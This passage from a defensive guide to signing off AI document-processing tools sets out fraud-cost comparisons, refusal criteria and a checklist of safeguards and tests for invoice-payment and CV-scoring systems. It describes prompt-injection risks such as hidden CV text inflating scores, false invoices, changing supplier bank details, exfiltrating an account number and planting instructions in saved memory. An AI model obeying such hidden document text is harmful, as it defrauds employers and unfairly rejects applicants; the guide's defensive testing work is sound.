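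Smaller losses can simply be compared with the tool's savings. A tool that saves £3,000 of clerks' time a month saves £36,000 a year, so one successful fraud of £40,000 would outweigh a year's savings. With a £500 limit, it would take more than 70 successful frauds a year to outweigh them. This comparison doesn't work when someone else bears the harm. An employer's savings don't compensate an applicant who lost an interview to someone with hidden text in their CV.

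The person signing off should also refuse a system if nobody can check its decisions against evidence from outside the document and a wrong decision would do serious harm and probably go unnoticed. They should also refuse a system that depends on careful review if the company has too few reviewers to provide it. Refusal can be partial, so an employer might reject a tool that turns applicants down but accept one that extracts employment dates for a recruiter to read.

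### A sign-off checklist

The checklist has one row for each sink, and a named person accepts each remaining risk. If anyone can't fill in a cell, the system isn't ready. For the invoice and CV systems, it might look like this:

| Sink | Safeguard | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Match with the order; caps per payment, per supplier and in total; approval above £500 | The script pays out as much as it can; attackers submit false invoices | Losses up to the total cap; reviewers approve a plausible false invoice |
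| Supplier's bank details | The model can't change them; staff phone the supplier | The script tries every route to a change | A fraudster deceives the staff |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | Approved addresses only; little private data within reach | The script tries to send a made-up account number out | A channel that nobody has found |
| Saved memory | No free text from outsiders | The script saves an instruction, and the tester looks for it in the next session | False facts in the permitted fields |
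| CV score | Visible text only; a quotation for each claim; a person reads each CV before any rejection | The script gives a weak applicant full marks; attackers edit CVs | Visible lies, and reviewers who follow the score |
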